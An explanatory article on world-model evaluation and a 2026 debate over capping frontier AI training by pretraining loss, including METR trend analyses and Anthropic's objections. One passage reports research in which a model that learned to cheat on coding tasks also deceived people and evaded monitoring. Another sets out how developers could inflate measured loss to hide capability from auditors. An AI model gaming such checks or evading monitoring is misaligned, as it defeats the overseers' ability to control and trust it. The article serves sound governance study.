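Newer world models often predict their own internal summary of the next observation instead of its pixels. Their losses aren't comparable, because each model sets its own scale. Halving every number in the summary would cut a squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) used a measure that is comparable across models, and still found that the largest gain in accuracy came with the smallest gain in planning performance. The gains were measured in different environments, which may explain some of the mismatch. Accuracy was still somewhat informative, since both prediction and planning were much worse where training data were sparse.

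Realistic video does not guarantee task success either. *World-in-World* (2025) found that visual quality mattered less for task success than controllability (how faithfully the predicted video follows the robot's actions). In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), models predicted touch sensor readings while a simulated robot inserted an HDMI plug. Genie Envisioner's predictions matched the real readings better than Vidar's (0.456 against 0.278 on a similarity scale), but Genie Envisioner never completed the task, while Vidar succeeded 70% of the time. However, a third model, Wan 2.2, had the best predictions and a 100% success rate.

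A more direct test is to run whole attempts inside the world model and compare the success rates with those of real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) did this for 12 combinations of policy and task and found a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. Training on failed attempts reduced how much its world model overestimated success. According to the fitted lines, a policy that never succeeds on a real robot would have a success rate of about 18% in the model trained without those attempts and about 11% in the model trained with them.

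## Pretraining loss as a measure of frontier models

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Anthropic replied that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for instance, had a lower loss than its o3 but a lower score on an index of ability. OpenAI trained o3 heavily with RL, which comes after pretraining and so can't affect pretraining loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show that lower loss made GPT-4.5 worse, but it does show that a safety limit based on loss alone could block GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

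### Loss on OpenAI's own code

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Predicting data is equivalent to compressing it. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could store a million tokens in about 179 kilobytes, and a model with a loss of 0.76 could store them in about 137 kilobytes.

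OpenAI measured its base models on held-out code from its own codebase. It had already relied on internal code for GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, public benchmarks had become unreliable because their questions often appeared in models' training data, whereas OpenAI kept this code out of its training data.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well these losses match the models' perceived performance, even though loss doesn't measure success at any task.

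Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The proposal, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would stay in place until developers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Loss is relevant to that milestone because it correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning, as draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

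A limit on loss would also cover progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic's chief architect has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

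### A faster fall since early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which covered 13 models. It fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

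The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the fall is about four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the trend.

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The change in slope coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. If this is right, the steep fall may not continue. Anthropic's losses give this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR found the change less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly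 flat.

The way the loss was measured may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses don't correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, and each one is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

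Another possible distortion is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open models' losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three correlated strongly. That makes this distortion less worrying, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

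### Ability rose while loss barely moved

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the models improved enormously. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models reason at length in writing before they answer, and developers train them with much more RL. On three of four measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

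The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and RL had not focused on these conditions. The other three mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress on the same index didn't roughly double in speed until late 2025, perhaps because it scaled up RL later. OpenAI's models therefore gained ability faster while their loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, showed a matching break in trend.

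Three METR researchers offered an explanation on December 5, 2026, in a research note that Techkoll describes. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, as well as in how well they predict text. Both capability indices let models use many output tokens, so a model can score higher by using them better, even if its base model's loss hasn't changed. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill, because the model has to predict each token of the code without first reasoning in writing.

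This explanation fits the years of flat loss quite well. It fits 2026 only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. Otherwise, the indices should have accelerated too. Better prediction may also matter less for these benchmarks than METR had expected. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

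### GPT-4.5 and o3

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's loss curve. The latest point is an unreleased model from November 2026. 机器之心 reports that it had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, so loss and capability are still at least partly related.

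Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that it takes no account of RL. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. These are the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

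GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.026 nats lower than o3's but scored 12 points lower. The two losses are probably comparable, since they come from the same developer and the same code. However, the losses are for the base models and the scores are for the finished models, and OpenAI had used RL to teach o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as we would expect if loss is a good guide to the quality of base models. GPT-4o and o1 show the effect of RL most clearly, because they had the same loss but scored 15.5 points apart.

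Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. None of these comparisons shows that loss ranks base models wrongly. To show that, a developer would have to train two base models with the same RL and find that the one with lower loss did worse. When Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with chess models, those with lower loss still did better.

The omission is much more serious for a safety limit than for choosing a base model. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) makes the same point about such a limit.

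### How much progress a limit would leave

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. The data were 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's ECI score with

$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where L is the base model's loss, adjusted for its tokenizer, and t is the release date. The coefficient c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

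If those rates held, a 20-point gain, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 2.9 years with a limit on loss and 1.5 years without one. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but that one might still be worthwhile.

The formula fits well (R² of 0.90), but it describes a period when developers were free to lower their loss. Under a limit, they would probably put more effort into RL and into letting models reason for longer, so abilities might improve faster than 6.9 points a year. But some open models learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would have less to learn from if the limit slowed those models too. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate applies to closed frontier models.

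Kaplan also objects to the shift towards RL, believing that RL may carry a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes earlier Anthropic research in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on loss could therefore slow progress from pretraining while encouraging developers to rely more on RL, which could be more dangerous.

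### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. Normally they want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit they might gain from a higher loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text with a Z in it, but could be extremely capable. Even a finite penalty would be enough to manipulate the measure. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss rises by about 0.1 nats.

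An auditor would notice a missing letter, but a developer could spread the same increase over every token. Suppose that a final step changes the model's probability p for each token to

$$q = 0.9\,p + \frac{0.1}{V}$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The tokens stay in the same order of probability, so a model that always picks the most likely one writes exactly the same text as before. But most correct tokens lose about a tenth of their probability, which raises the loss by up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.70 could be reported at almost 0.80. At the rate METR calculated for 2026, that would hide about eight months of progress.

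Developers could build nearly the same distortion into the parameters with label smoothing, an ordinary training method that gives a little of the target probability to every wrong token. An auditor who found label smoothing might not know whether the developer was cheating. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same problem with changes to the training objective, tokenizer or data, which a developer might have good reasons to make. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly train the model to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. This training should quickly undo label smoothing, but they worry about training data that raise the loss in ways that are harder to reverse.

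People disagree about how serious this is. Replying to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise the loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst cases and improve the rules.

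### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

A common limit also needs a common unit. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers its loss per token. Under a limit stated per token, Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they should. The usual correction is

$$\text{loss per byte} = \text{loss per token} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

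Suppose that two developers test their models on the same file of 10,000 bytes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss on the file (nats) | 2,000 | 2,275 |
| Loss per byte (nats) | 0.200 | 0.228 |

B has the lower loss per token, but A predicts the file better. OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the adjustment is not hard to make, and Ivanov made one for the open models.

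The correction works only if the developers use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data, and a company's models may predict its own code better because they trained on code in a similar style. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan therefore warns against comparing the two curves' heights and compares only their shapes. Even the slopes depend on the unit. If both developers in the example cut their total loss on the file by 100 nats, A's loss per token would fall by 0.040 and B's by 0.029.

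Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset for testing every company's models. This dataset would have to stay out of everyone's training data. A leak would make a model look closer to the limit than it was, so developers would at least have a reason to prevent leaks.

Even with a shared test, it would be unclear where to put the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach on the code. If that floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the loss above the floor. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove only 13%. The drop might therefore be a large advance or a modest one, and we can't tell from loss alone which new abilities would come with it.

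### Whether to limit loss anyway

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI development. They think RL could plausibly turn current base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then design more capable systems despite the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Those methods could leak to competitors, or cause a sudden jump in ability once someone lifted or broke the limit. Limiting research on pretraining methods as well would reduce this problem.

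Their main argument for a limit is that even a flawed one could become the basis for a better one. A limit that ignored RL would slow progress less than intended, but it would cause harm only if it displaced stronger measures or, as Kaplan fears, pushed companies into riskier training.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. o3's score would have counted under this scheme even though its loss had barely changed. Tests of finished models also have weaknesses. For example, their questions can leak into the training data, which is why OpenAI used held-out code for GPT-4.5.
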